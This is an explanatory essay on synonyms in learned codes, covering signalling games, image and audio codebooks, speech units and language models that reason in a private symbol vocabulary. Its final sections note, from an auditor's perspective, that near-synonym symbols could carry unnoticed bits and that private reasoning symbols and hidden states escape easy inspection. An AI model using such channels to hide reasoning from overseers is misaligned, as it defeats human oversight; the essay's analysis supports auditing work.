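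Hu and colleagues also connect their result with evolutionary game theory. A code is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it would drive out any rare variant. Trapa and Nowak showed in 2000 that only one-to-one codes are evolutionarily stable, and these require equal numbers of states and symbols. Codes with synonyms can be stable only in a weaker sense. A variant that uses the synonyms 1 and 2 in different proportions does just as well as the original, so neither drives out the other.

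The urn model makes the simplifying assumptions that players never forget, that all states are equally common, and that learning about one symbol for a cup does not change the counts for the others. In a neural network, all symbols share the same weights, so a change that helps with one can affect the rest. The theorem shows that synonyms can survive learning from success, but not how many a trained network will have.

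### How many synonyms neural networks keep

Conklin and Smith measured this in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* (2023). Their game has 15,625 possible sentences, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", and more than 300 million possible six-character strings, or about 20,000 strings per sentence. They trained networks of three sizes, with 20 runs per size, and scored the codes on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier.

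| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units in each hidden layer | 250 | 500 | 800 |
| Accuracy on new sentences similar to the training data | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of words | 72.9% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Synonymy | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Change in synonymy since early training | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.01 |

The larger networks had more synonymy but were no more accurate on familiar kinds of sentence. With 26 characters available, a synonymy score of 0.46 is equivalent to choosing among about 4.5 equally likely characters for each meaning, and a score of 0.63 to choosing among about 7.8. The extra variation did not clearly reduce accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, where Conklin found no significant correlation between network size and accuracy.

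The last row of the table compares each final code with the most varied code from the first ten passes through the training data. Small networks lost much of their early synonymy, while large ones kept nearly all of it. Conklin draws a parallel with research on human learners, where people with less memory are thought to drop rare forms because they cannot store them. On this account, limited capacity removes synonyms, and large networks keep more of them because they have more capacity.

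The changes during training also fit the argument about rewards. Early in training, small networks with more regular codes handled unfamiliar combinations much better, but this relationship faded as training continued. Apparently, a code has to be regular enough to do the job, but gains little from being more regular than that. But none of the codes was close to completely regular, so the experiment can't show whether the last few synonyms would matter.

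Conklin later extended this kind of measurement from strings to the internal vectors of language models with up to 12 billion parameters. When applied to vectors, it measures how much a model's representation of a meaning varies, not synonymy in a vocabulary.

### The tendency towards low entropy

*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier result that seems to conflict with this. It found that trained agents use messages with little more entropy than the task requires. In one of the games, the sender sees a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits. The receiver sees some of the digits and has to work out the others from a single symbol, which the sender picks from a vocabulary of 1,024.

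Suppose the sender sees an eight-digit binary number and the receiver sees four of its digits. The sender can convey the other four with 16 symbols, which gives an entropy of 4 bits. It could also use a separate symbol for each of the 256 numbers, which gives an entropy of 8 bits. Each combination of missing digits would then have 16 symbols, which the receiver could treat as synonyms. Both codes earn the full payoff. In the runs that succeeded, the entropy of the agents' codes stayed close to the minimum under three training methods, and it changed little when the researchers changed the number of available symbols to 256 or 4,096.

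In a second game, the agents sorted pictures of two handwritten digits into 2 to 100 classes. The entropy of the messages again tended to stay near the minimum, even though the sender could have described each picture in detail and left the sorting to the receiver.

We can treat the excess over the minimum in this second game as a measure of synonymy. If the receiver always finds the right class, then

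H(symbol) = H(class) + H(symbol | class).

The first term on the right is the minimum that the task requires. The second is the variation among symbols for the same class, which was 1 bit in the code with four cups and eight symbols. This variation was usually small in the codes that Kharitonov and colleagues studied.

The payoff argument doesn't predict this. Kharitonov and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of coordination, since the receiver has to learn every extra symbol. Until it does, the new symbol yields a lower payoff than an established one. The second premise of the payoff argument is therefore false for much of training, even if it is true at the end. Consistent with this, codes that started with more entropy than the task required generally lost entropy during training, while those that started with less gained some.

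The pressure also depends on the receiver using the messages. When the receiver could see all eight digits, it needed no information from the sender, but the symbols still carried far more than zero bits. The researchers then shuffled the messages between rounds, and the receiver's accuracy hardly changed. The receiver had been ignoring the messages, so the sender could vary its symbols without disrupting coordination.

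Much of the apparent conflict with Conklin and Smith arises because the two teams measured different things. Kharitonov and colleagues tested each sender by always taking its most probable symbol. A sender that emits symbol 3 in 60% of cases and symbol 7 in 40% would emit only symbol 3 in such a test, so the results would not show that it varies between the two. They also calculated the entropy of whole messages, while Conklin and Smith looked at single characters within a string.

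Measuring synonymy over whole messages can give a very different result from measuring it over single characters, even for the same code. To identify one of 15,625 equally common sentences, the messages need at least log₂ 15,625 = 13.9 bits of entropy. A sender with one string for each sentence meets this minimum, but it can still get a high synonymy score if its character for Ollie varies from sentence to sentence.

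The games also differed in how much of the sender's knowledge the receiver needed. In the number game, the sender could have used symbols to convey things the receiver didn't need, whereas in Conklin and Smith's game the receiver needed everything the sender knew. When Kharitonov and colleagues allowed longer messages or larger vocabularies in the number game with strings, the entropy was further above the minimum. Together, the two results suggest that training discourages separate messages for differences that the receiver can ignore, but does much less to make the parts of a long message uniform.

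### Noise in the channel

Synonyms can be useful when the channel is noisy. If the channel often turns 3 into 7 and both symbols mean north, the error does no harm, whereas the sender and receiver would lose the round if 7 meant south.

Early research on noise mostly looked for compositional codes, in which the meaning of a message comes from the meanings of its parts, rather than for synonyms. In *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021) proved that noise can lead agents to compositional codes, and their experiments confirmed this for a range of noise levels. One plausible reason is that a damaged compositional message is still useful. A receiver that gets the symbol for "red" but not the one for "hat" can at least rule out everything that isn't red.

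Two experiments from 2025 tested whether noise makes codes more redundant, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained a sender to describe a photograph in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and a receiver to find that photograph among as many as 1,024. In the noisy version, the channel blanked out each symbol with a fixed probability. Agents trained with and without noise both reached 99% accuracy on a clear channel with 1,024 photographs. When the channel blanked out half of the symbols on average, accuracy was 82% for the agents trained with noise and 11% for the others.

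Vital and colleagues conclude that the noisy training made the messages redundant. In the terms used here, this is redundancy within a message, because the information about the photograph must be spread over several symbols. But it also implies a kind of synonymy for the receiver. There are 252 ways to blank out five of ten symbols, and a robust receiver responds to most of the resulting strings as it would to the full message, even though the sender may have emitted only one string.

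In *Noise May Drown Out Words but Foster Compositionality*, Klamra, Keur and Alhama (2025) trained a sender to describe an item and a receiver to choose among five candidates. The item was either a list of attributes, such as those of an animal or a tool, or a picture of a coloured shape. The sender had ten symbols, and the maximum message length varied from two to five symbols. They tested two kinds of noise. An erasure channel replaces a symbol with a blank, so the receiver can detect where a symbol is missing. A deletion channel removes the symbol and closes the gap. They varied the error rate from 0 to 30% and trained 20 models for each setting.

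In most settings, the sender's messages became less redundant as noise increased. Moderate erasure made the codes for attribute lists more compositional, and deletion had a similar effect on the codes for pictures. Klamra and colleagues suggest that compositionality rather than redundancy may explain why codes from noisy training are robust.

Their measure of redundancy is R = 1 − H/Hₘₐₓ, where H is the entropy of the messages and Hₘₐₓ is the highest entropy possible for messages of that length. Synonyms raise H and therefore lower R, so a fall in R can accompany an increase in synonymy. The cup code, with eight equally common symbols, has an R of zero. If the sender dropped one synonym for each cup, H would fall from 3 bits to 2 and R would rise to a third.

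There is some evidence of such an increase in one setting, which used attribute lists and a deletion channel. As noise increased, the entropy of the sender's messages rose, while the information they carried about the object fell. The difference between these quantities is H(message | object), so the sender must have used a wider range of messages for the same object. Unlike Kharitonov's team, Klamra and colleagues let the sender choose its symbols at random during testing, so their figures include the resulting variation. The messages also became longer, which left more room for them to vary.

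The simplest reason for noise to favour synonyms is that confusing two symbols does no harm if they have the same meaning. Neither experiment tests this. Blanks and deletions never turn one valid symbol into another, so the agents could not benefit from synonyms in this way.

### Penalties on vocabulary size

Designers can also change the payoff directly. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained simulated agents that moved around a flat world with coloured landmarks. An agent might have the private goal that the red agent should go to the blue landmark, and it had to convey this with a vocabulary of up to 20 symbols. Besides the reward for reaching goals, each use of symbol k earned log p(k), where

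p(k) = nₖ / (α + n − 1).

Here nₖ is the number of times agents have used the symbol, n is the total for all symbols, and α is a constant that leaves some probability for new symbols. The logarithm is negative, so the term is a penalty that is smallest for popular symbols.

Suppose that α is 1 and that agents have used symbols 1,000 times, including 600 uses of symbol 3 and 200 of symbol 7. The reward for each further 3 is ln 0.6 = −0.51, and for each 7 it is ln 0.2 = −1.61. Even if both symbols lead to the same act, the reward for a 7 is 1.10 lower. As the agents switch to 3, the gap widens. Mordatch and Abbeel based this reward on work by Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen, in which words reproduce in proportion to how often speakers use them.

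Averaged over many uses, the penalty is almost exactly the entropy of the vocabulary. In the cup game, agents could reduce it from 3 bits to 2 by dropping synonyms, without losing any rounds. To reduce it further, they would have to use one symbol for several cups or use some symbols so rarely that they lose rounds. A mild penalty therefore removes synonyms first, while a strong one can create homonyms.

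The agents used many symbols early in training and then settled on a smaller set, with a largely consistent symbol for each meaning. Mordatch and Abbeel attribute this to the penalty, which discouraged synonyms. When they tried limiting the agents to fewer symbols, training got stuck on codes that confused different concepts. The extra symbols evidently helped the agents find a good code, even though the agents didn't need them afterwards. Designers therefore have a reason to start with more symbols than the agents will need, but without a penalty, some of the extra symbols may remain as synonyms.

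### Competition between names

In the naming game, a model that goes back to work by Luc Steels in the 1990s, synonyms disappear without any penalty in the payoff. A population of agents has to agree on a name for an object. In a simple version, each agent keeps a list of the names it knows, and two agents meet at random in each round:

1. The speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
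2. If the hearer doesn't know the name, it adds it to its own list.
3. If the hearer does know it, both agents delete every other name for the object.

Suppose one agent has two names for the same meaning, 3 and 7, and meets another that has only 7. If the first agent says 3, the hearer adds it and ends up with both names. If it says 7, the hearer recognizes the name and both agents keep only 7. Synonyms therefore multiply while agents are still learning the names others use, and agents delete them later as more exchanges succeed.

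A finite population eventually agrees on a single name with probability 1. From any starting point, one agent could by chance say the same name twice in a row to each of the others, after which everyone would know only that name. This is improbable but always possible, and once the population agrees, nothing changes any more.

The crucial difference from the urn model is that rival names are deleted. Suppose that each success with 1 for the north cup added a 1 to the sender's north urn and removed a 3, and each success with 3 added a 3 and removed a 1. The total number of 1s and 3s would stay constant, but the balance would shift back and forth until one symbol ran out and the sender could never draw it for north again. Which symbol survived would depend on chance, with better odds for the one with more copies in the urn.

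## Large, redundant codebooks for images and speech

Synonyms survive in signalling games because nothing removes them, but designers of image and sound codebooks create them by adding entries to reduce rounding error. Vector quantisation replaces each vector with its nearest entry and discards the difference. If the vectors were single numbers between 0 and 1, the error would be at most 0.05 with ten evenly spaced entries and 0.005 with a hundred. Longer vectors need far more entries for the same gain. Halving the spacing takes twice as many entries in one dimension, four times as many in two, and 256 times as many in eight. Image codebooks have grown accordingly. Guo and colleagues report an increase from 1,024 entries to 16,384, and in some cases 262,144.

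Large codebooks have a drawback when a second model has to generate the symbols. To make a new picture, an autoregressive model predicts each symbol from those before it, and the decoder turns the finished sequence into an image. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of rebuilt and generated pictures with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Doubling the codebook from 8,192 to 16,384 entries improved the FID of rebuilt pictures from 2.36 to 2.26 but worsened that of generated ones from 18.16 to 27.98. Guidance, a sampling technique that pushes the model towards the requested category, narrowed the gap for generated pictures, with an FID of 5.87 for the smaller codebook and 6.43 for the larger.

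### Why neighbouring entries become near-synonyms

A small change in the decoder's input usually makes a small change in the picture. As designers add entries to the codebook, neighbouring entries get closer together, so swapping one for another changes the picture less.

The model that predicts the symbols can't use the similarity between rows, because it trains on row numbers alone. Choosing a row similar to the right one is penalised as much as choosing a row that would ruin the picture. Suppose the earlier symbols show that the next patch is plain blue sky, and that 32 rows serve equally well and occur equally often. The best possible predictor gives each a probability of 1/32, so it is right about 3% of the time and has an average loss of log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

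Real models are not much more accurate than this. Guo and colleagues report that an image generator with two billion parameters predicted less than 7% of symbols correctly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although it produces good pictures. A substitution test is still needed to show that the entries are near-synonyms, because low accuracy could also mean that the content of the next patch is hard to guess.

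### Swapping entries within a cluster

Guo and colleagues tested whether similar codebook entries are interchangeable in LlamaGen, an image generator with 16,384 entries. They sorted the entries into 2,048 clusters, averaging eight entries each, with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around average points. After the model had generated all the symbols for a picture, they replaced each one with a random entry from the same cluster. The decoded pictures kept their structure and content and differed only in detail. They showed this with example pictures and did not report a score.

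*Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* reports measurements from a similar test. It defines the "code distance" between two entries as a rank, so an entry's nearest neighbour is at distance 1 and the next nearest is at distance 2. The researchers replaced the entries encoding a picture with others at a given distance and compared the result with the original photograph. With no replacement, the mean squared error was 0.076, which is the ordinary loss from quantisation. At a code distance of 12, the error was 0.104 and a measure of perceptual difference had risen from 55.8 to 66.4, but the pictures still looked nearly identical to the originals. The differences grew at larger distances.

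A larger test shows that the swaps do have a cost. Tang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Discriminative Codebook Prior for Autoregressive Image Generation*, encoded 50,000 photographs with LlamaGen's codebook, swapped every symbol within its cluster and decoded the results. They compared k-means with a method of their own, which repeatedly merges the two closest clusters:

| Number of clusters | Average entries per cluster | FID with k-means | FID with merging |
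|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 4.14 | 3.48 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8.27 | 7.23 |

Even with only two entries per cluster, the FID rose by more than half. A viewer may not notice the change in any one picture, but the loss of detail is measurable across thousands of pictures, so the entries in a cluster are only near-synonyms.

The difference between the last two columns reflects an objection to k-means. Tang and colleagues argue that codebooks are crowded in some regions and sparse in others, and that k-means tends to split the crowded regions and group unlike entries from the sparse ones. For example, if six entries lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5 and 9, k-means with three clusters can settle on {0, 0.1}, {0.2, 0.3} and {5, 9} if it starts from 0, 0.3 and 5. This splits four near-synonyms and joins two entries that have little in common. Merging the closest clusters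 until three remain gives {0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3}, {5} and {9}.

Tang and colleagues also object to k-means' use of average points. The average of several entries may lie where no real entry would, so distance from it can mislead. Their method instead averages the distances between individual entries. Code distance can also mislead, since the twelfth-nearest neighbour may be close in a crowded region and far in a sparse one.

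### Predicting the cluster first

If choosing among near-synonyms is much of the difficulty, a model should do better when it can postpone that choice. Guo and colleagues trained one model to predict only which of 512 clusters of similar entries each symbol belongs to. A second model then chose the exact entries for the whole picture in a single step. This lowered the FID (lower is better) for three sizes of LlamaGen, from 5.46 to 4.15, from 3.80 to 2.97 and from 3.39 to 2.76. With the smallest model, 100 passes through the training data gave about the same quality as 300 passes without clusters. The method needs clusters of similar entries, because the second model couldn't recover the exact entries when the researchers assigned them to clusters at random.

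Part of the gain comes from extra capacity. The second model has 343 million parameters, which brings the smallest system to 430 million. That system's FID of 4.15 is worse than the 3.80 of an ordinary LlamaGen with 343 million. The middle system is better evidence that capacity doesn't explain the whole gain. With 653 million parameters in total, it beat an ordinary model with 775 million, at 2.97 against 3.39.

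The cluster-oriented study kept a single model and added a penalty for missing the right cluster. This reduced the smallest model's FID from 5.46 to 5.14, and 175 passes through the data with the penalty worked almost as well as 300 without it. In shorter runs, the penalty lowered the FID from 7.14 to 6.77 when clusters grouped similar entries, and to 6.96 when they followed the codebook's original, largely arbitrary order. About half of the benefit therefore did not depend on the entries in a cluster being near-synonyms.

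Tang and colleagues tried the simplest approach, which was to train the model on clusters and let chance pick the entry. They also tested a small extra network that made the choice instead:

| Clusters the model predicts | FID, random entry | FID, entry chosen by small network |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (no merging) | 5.29 | – |
| 8,192 | 4.83 | 5.02 |
| 4,096 | 5.52 | 5.66 |
| 2,048 | 9.44 | 5.85 |
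| 1,024 | 18.70 | 7.21 |

Halving the vocabulary improved the pictures, even though the system then chose at random among the original codes in each cluster. Further merging removed distinctions that mattered. At 2,048 clusters, the number used in Guo and colleagues' swapping test, random choice nearly doubled the FID, so the example pictures from that test probably make the damage look smaller than it is. The best amount of merging also depends on the codebook. With GigaTok, which has a much larger encoder and decoder, even halving the vocabulary made the pictures slightly worse, raising the FID from 3.39 to 3.65.

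### How a large codebook uses up the data

Zheng and colleagues give a different reason why large codebooks are hard to predict. Their training set has 1,281,167 pictures, so identifying one of them takes log₂ 1,281,167 = 20.3 bits. A symbol from a codebook of 16,384 entries can carry log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits. If every symbol carries as much as it can, the number of symbols needed to single out one picture is

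log₂ N / log₂ K = 20.3 / 14 = 1.45, rounded up to 2,

where N is the number of pictures and K the size of the codebook. Each picture in their system has 256 symbols. The counts match the calculation closely:

| Opening symbols known | Distinct openings | Pictures per opening | Entropy of the next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 78.2 | 6.33 bits |
| 2 | 1,251,312 | 1.02 | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 1,274,113 | 1.01 | 0.002 bits |

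The first two symbols are enough to uniquely identify 96.6% of the pictures. For each of these, the data contain only one example of what comes next, so a model can't learn which other continuations are possible. Zheng and colleagues call this sudden drop the "entropy cliff". The drop is more gradual in text. In their comparison, the first token of a text used 60.5% of the available capacity, against 97.1% for the first image symbol.

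Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, kept the model's predictions spread out, so it did not simply memorise the single continuation. From the third to the sixteenth position, the predictions had an average entropy of 13.5 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 11,600 equally likely entries. Near-synonyms probably add to the problem, though Zheng and colleagues don't test this. Two pictures that begin with the same blue sky may start with different rows, and are then counted as having nothing in common.

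The proposed remedy allows only two entries at the first position and gradually raises the limit to 16,384 at the last. Without guidance, the FID of generated pictures improved from 27.98 to 14.80, while that of rebuilt pictures worsened from 2.26 to 2.77. A version with almost the same total capacity as a fixed codebook of 8,192 entries still scored better, 14.70 against 18.16, so the reduction in capacity doesn't explain the gain. But the scheme suits an encoder whose symbols each describe the whole picture. When each symbol stood for a particular region, the early regions were rebuilt less well, and the FID of rebuilt pictures worsened from 2.16 to 3.92.

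### One sound, several sequences

Audio codecs, which compress sound into symbols and rebuild it, usually apply several codebooks in layers. The first layer's entry approximates the vector, the second layer's entry approximates the error that remains, and so on. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, tested whether a codec gives the same sound the same symbols. They encoded a full recording, cut out a segment of 0.2 seconds, encoded the segment alone and counted how often the two sets of symbols matched:

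| Codec | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 74.7% | 48.6% | 17.9% |
| DAC | 63.4% | 36.9% | 30.9% |
| HiFiCodec (four layers) | 61.9% | 23.2% | – |
| SpeechTokenizer | 41.5% | 16.1% | 5.3% |
| FunCodec | 29.3% | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People can hardly hear a difference between the two reconstructions, according to Liu and colleagues, although they did not score this comparison.

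The inconsistency arises because each symbol also depends on the surrounding sound. In the encoder that Liu and colleagues analyse, each symbol stands for 320 samples of audio but depends on 2,718, so cutting out a segment changes the input for many of its symbols. Deeper layers are less consistent, partly because they encode fine acoustic detail and partly because a different entry in the first layer changes the error that all later layers encode.

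The encoder makes no random choices, so a sound's surroundings determine which synonym it uses, just as the next word determines whether we use "a" or "an". In entropy terms, H(symbol | sound) is above zero, but H(symbol | sound, surroundings) is zero.

Designers can reduce context-dependent synonyms to make prediction easier, with almost no loss of sound quality. Liu and colleagues retrained a codec with a penalty for encoding a segment differently alone and in context, and for reacting to small, inaudible changes in the sound. Consistency in the first layer reached 96.1%, and the rebuilt speech scored about as well as that of the best existing codec at the same data rate. Training a speech generator on the new symbols cut its word error rate from 4.73% to 1.84%.

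Codec symbols can also look more like language than they are. *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (Park, Takamichi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 configurations of six codecs with English and Mandarin text. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Codec sequences of three symbols came closer to this pattern than sequences of two, four or six. Configurations whose sequences were less compressible also produced clearer and more natural speech, but they tended to have more codebooks, which could explain both the lower compressibility and the better speech. Low compressibility is also not evidence that a code has few synonyms, because evenly used synonyms make a sequence harder to compress.

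### Speech units and phonemes

A second kind of speech symbol comes from models that learn from recordings without transcripts. Researchers cluster the model's internal vectors and use each cluster's number as a symbol, or "unit". They can compare these units with linguists' existing inventory of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, such as the first sounds of "fan" and "van".

Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, scored how well units match phonemes and speakers on a scale from 0 to 100. For HuBERT, a widely used speech model, the results were:

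| Number of units | Match with phonemes | Match with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 45.5 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 46.6 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 43.3 | 5.2 |

The phoneme score falls when several units represent the same phoneme, even if each unit represents only one. Sicherman and Adi therefore attribute the drop at 2,000 units to redundancy. But the speaker score keeps rising, so some of the extra units carry information about who is talking and are synonyms only if the receiver ignores the voice.

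Other measurements also show that one phoneme corresponds to many units. Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, calculated the entropy of the units for each of 40 sound categories in American English. The average was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0, an English model, and 3.52 bits for its multilingual relative XLSR, equivalent to about 16 and 11 equally likely units per category. Every category used more than one unit. Vowels, which vary more between speakers and contexts, had more entropy than consonants. The mapping from units to phonemes is tighter. Labrak et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, found that most of the 250 units from another model, WavLM, corresponded mainly to particular phonemes.

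Abdullah and colleagues conclude that units stand for events smaller than a phoneme. Sicherman and Adi found evidence that a unit's sound also depends on the units around it. They built speech by replacing each HuBERT unit with a fixed snippet of recorded sound, then transcribed the result with software. With 100 units and one snippet per unit, 57% of the characters were wrong. The error fell to 6% when the choice of snippet also depended on the units before and after. A dictionary with one sound per unit would therefore be a poor guide to this code.

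Sicherman and Adi also found a way to detect redundant units without phoneme labels. They encode a recording, decode it to sound, encode that sound again and count which units changed into which others. Units that often change into each other are candidates for merging. With HuBERT, using these counts to merge 2,000 units down to 200 reduced the error rate in telling sounds apart across speakers from 7.5% with ordinary k-means to 6.1%. With another model, CPC, merging down to 50 units raised the error rate from 7.8% to 10.6%.

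### What vectors and decoders add

In the cup game, an auditor has to run trials to discover that 3 and 7 are alike, but with a codebook, the auditor can first compute the distance between every pair of rows and then test the closest pairs. For each test, the decoder produces a picture or a sound that a person can judge without a dictionary. The statistics of the symbols can also be informative when there is something outside the code to compare them with. Abdullah and colleagues found that phonetically similar sounds had similar distributions of units, with correlations above 0.6 between phonetic distance and the distance between distributions.

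But decoding a symbol shows only how it affects the decoder. A language model that takes the same symbols as input receives their row numbers in the codebook and learns its own vector for each, so it may respond differently to two symbols that look alike when decoded. If each of the 256 symbols in a picture had one visually interchangeable partner, the choices between partners could carry 256 bits that a viewer would be unlikely to notice.

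The advantage ends when the symbols don't encode a picture or a sound. An auditor can still measure the distances between the vectors of symbols that a language model reserves for its own reasoning. But the rest of the model turns those symbols into more computation, which the auditor also has to interpret.

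## Language models that reason in a private vocabulary

A language model that reasons in English may write more than a thousand tokens before it answers a mathematics problem, which makes the answer slow and expensive. In *Thinking Without Words*, the IBM researchers Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write a short string of invented symbols instead, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. Their main version uses a vocabulary of 64 symbols, labelled with letters such as F and AD, and limits each string to 128 symbols.

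In one example, the task is to count the five-digit integers that are divisible by 5 and have digits that add up to 20. A model that reasons in English counts 597 such numbers ending in 0 and 519 ending in 5, and explains each step. The model with the private vocabulary outputs a string that begins R, C, M, BA, Q, AD, then gives the same total, 1,116, with no explanation.

### How the symbols acquire a use

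The new symbols start with random vectors, so at first they convey nothing. Training begins with three rounds of warm-up on questions that come with English reasoning and a correct answer. Each round has two phases:

1. The model trains on the question, the English reasoning, a string of symbols and the answer, in that order. The symbols may attend to (draw information from) the question and the English reasoning. The answer may attend to the question and the symbols, but not to the English reasoning. Anything in the reasoning that helps with the answer therefore has to pass through the symbols' positions.
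2. The researchers remove the English reasoning. The model writes a string of symbols from the question alone, then trains on that string together with the correct answer.

In the first round, the strings in phase 1 are random. For each step of the English reasoning, the researchers insert at least one symbol and at most half as many symbols as the step has tokens, each drawn from the 64 with equal odds. From the second round on, the model, which can see the English reasoning, chooses the symbols.

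Reinforcement learning follows. For each question, the model writes several strings, each followed by an answer, and it can choose only from the reserved symbols until a string ends. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores each answer from 0 to 10. Training then makes a string and its answer more likely if the answer scored above the average for that question.

This procedure does little to prevent synonyms. The random draws at the start make each of the 64 symbols equally likely in every context, so the symbols begin as interchangeable. Any difference in meaning has to develop later, from the symbols' different starting vectors and the model's choices. The scorer's instructions include no criterion for the symbols, so synonyms earn the same reward, as in a simple signalling game. Training also penalises the model for moving far from its behaviour after the warm-up. If the warmed-up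 model used two synonyms in a ratio of two to one, the penalty is smaller for keeping that ratio than for dropping either symbol.

### Accuracy and length

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The figures in brackets are the average number of tokens per question, including the answer. The model in the first column was trained on answers alone, while the other two were also trained with reinforcement learning.

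| Test | Direct answer | English reasoning | Private vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.8 (394) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 54.9 (298) | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 51.3 (331) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4 (499) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
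| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 18.9 (2,745) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

On MATH-500, reasoning in the private vocabulary lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and used less than a tenth of the tokens. The larger Qwen3-32B lost only 0.4 points, scoring 94.6% with 167 tokens when it used the private vocabulary and 95.0% with 1,832 tokens without it.

The AIME result is weak evidence. The test has 30 problems, so the difference of 1.2 points is about a third of a problem, and the original Qwen3-8B scored 23.3% without any of this training. The token count is more informative. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be symbols from the private vocabulary, so on average more than 3,300 are ordinary text in the answer. The model may well do much of its working there, where a person can read it. Even some short answers contain a little working. For example, when asked for the height of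 a triangle, the model names Heron's formula, gives the area as 84 and divides twice the area by the base.

Both training stages were necessary. Reinforcement learning without the warm-up gave 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model's 82.4%, and the warm-up alone gave 88.0%.

### Do the symbols mean anything?

The model evidently makes use of differences between symbols, though not necessarily between all of them. Ramji and colleagues tested vocabularies of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 symbols, and larger vocabularies improved the scores on MATH-500, AlpacaEval and HotpotQA, up to a point. If the strings helped only by giving the model more steps of computation before it answers, a single symbol repeated many times would have done as well. On HotpotQA, scores rose almost steadily up to 64 symbols and then declined. On the other two tests they levelled off or fell slightly, and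 the researchers chose 64 as the best size. As the vocabulary grew, more symbols went almost unused, even though training had begun by using all of them equally.

After reinforcement learning, the symbols' frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in human languages. The symbol F was far more common than any other. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses some symbols for frequent concepts and reserves others for rare ones.

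Frequencies alone can't show whether symbols stand for different concepts or are synonyms. Suppose that four symbols appear 1,200, 600, 400 and 300 times, which is exactly Zipf's law. They might stand for four concepts of decreasing frequency, or they might be four synonyms that the model picks with probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Uneven use also developed in the model that skipped the warm-up, although its distribution looked less like a power law. That model did no better than the original one, so symbols can be used unevenly without being useful.

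Scrambling the symbols is a better test, because it changes what the model has to work with when it answers. The researchers shuffled each string and let the model answer from the shuffled version:

| MATH-500 accuracy | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private vocabulary, warm-up only | 87.4% | 83.2% | −4.2 |
| Private vocabulary, with reinforcement learning | 90.6% | 82.8% | −7.8 |
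| English, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 81.6% | −11.0 |

The order of the symbols therefore matters, and matters more after reinforcement learning. The comparison with English is only approximate, because the researchers shuffled individual symbols of the private code but whole steps of the English reasoning.

With shuffled symbols, the model did worse than the model trained to answer directly, which scored 85.8%. Shuffling therefore did more than remove the benefit of the symbols. The shuffled strings may have misled the model, or they may have been so unlike those in training that they disrupted its answers. A useful control would be to give the model an intact string from a different question. If that did little harm, the loss from shuffling would come mostly from the unfamiliar order.

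The result shows that the answers depend on the strings, which isn't true of every system of this kind. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that four models that reason in continuous vectors kept roughly the same accuracy when those vectors were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative vector. Ramji and colleagues call their result "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior", but a code that gave each whole string an arbitrary meaning would also fail if shuffled, so the result doesn't show that a string's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts.

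Cutting the strings short also reduced accuracy, so the later symbols contribute too. The model scored 87.1% on MATH-500 with only the first 64 symbols and 84.6% with only the first 32.

Ramji and colleagues report no measure of synonymy, so nobody knows how redundant the vocabulary is. Performance may have stopped improving beyond 64 symbols because the extra symbols were synonyms, because the model hardly used them, or because they marked distinctions that were of no use in the tests. A substitution test could help distinguish between these explanations. 64 symbols form 2,016 pairs, few enough to test them all.

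### What the printed symbols leave out

A string of 128 symbols from a vocabulary of 64 can carry at most

128 × log₂ 64 = 128 × 6 = 768 bits,

enough for 96 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. Uneven use lowers this limit. If the symbols followed Zipf's law exactly, each would carry at most 4.9 bits, and the whole string about 620.

However, this limit applies only to the printed symbols, and the model's answer can depend on more than those. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a vector for that token, called a hidden state. At the bottom of the stack, the vector for F is the same wherever F appears. Each layer then mixes in information from earlier tokens, including the question. The model attends to these hidden states when it writes its answer, so an F after a question about triangles can pass on different information from an F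 after a question about birthdays.

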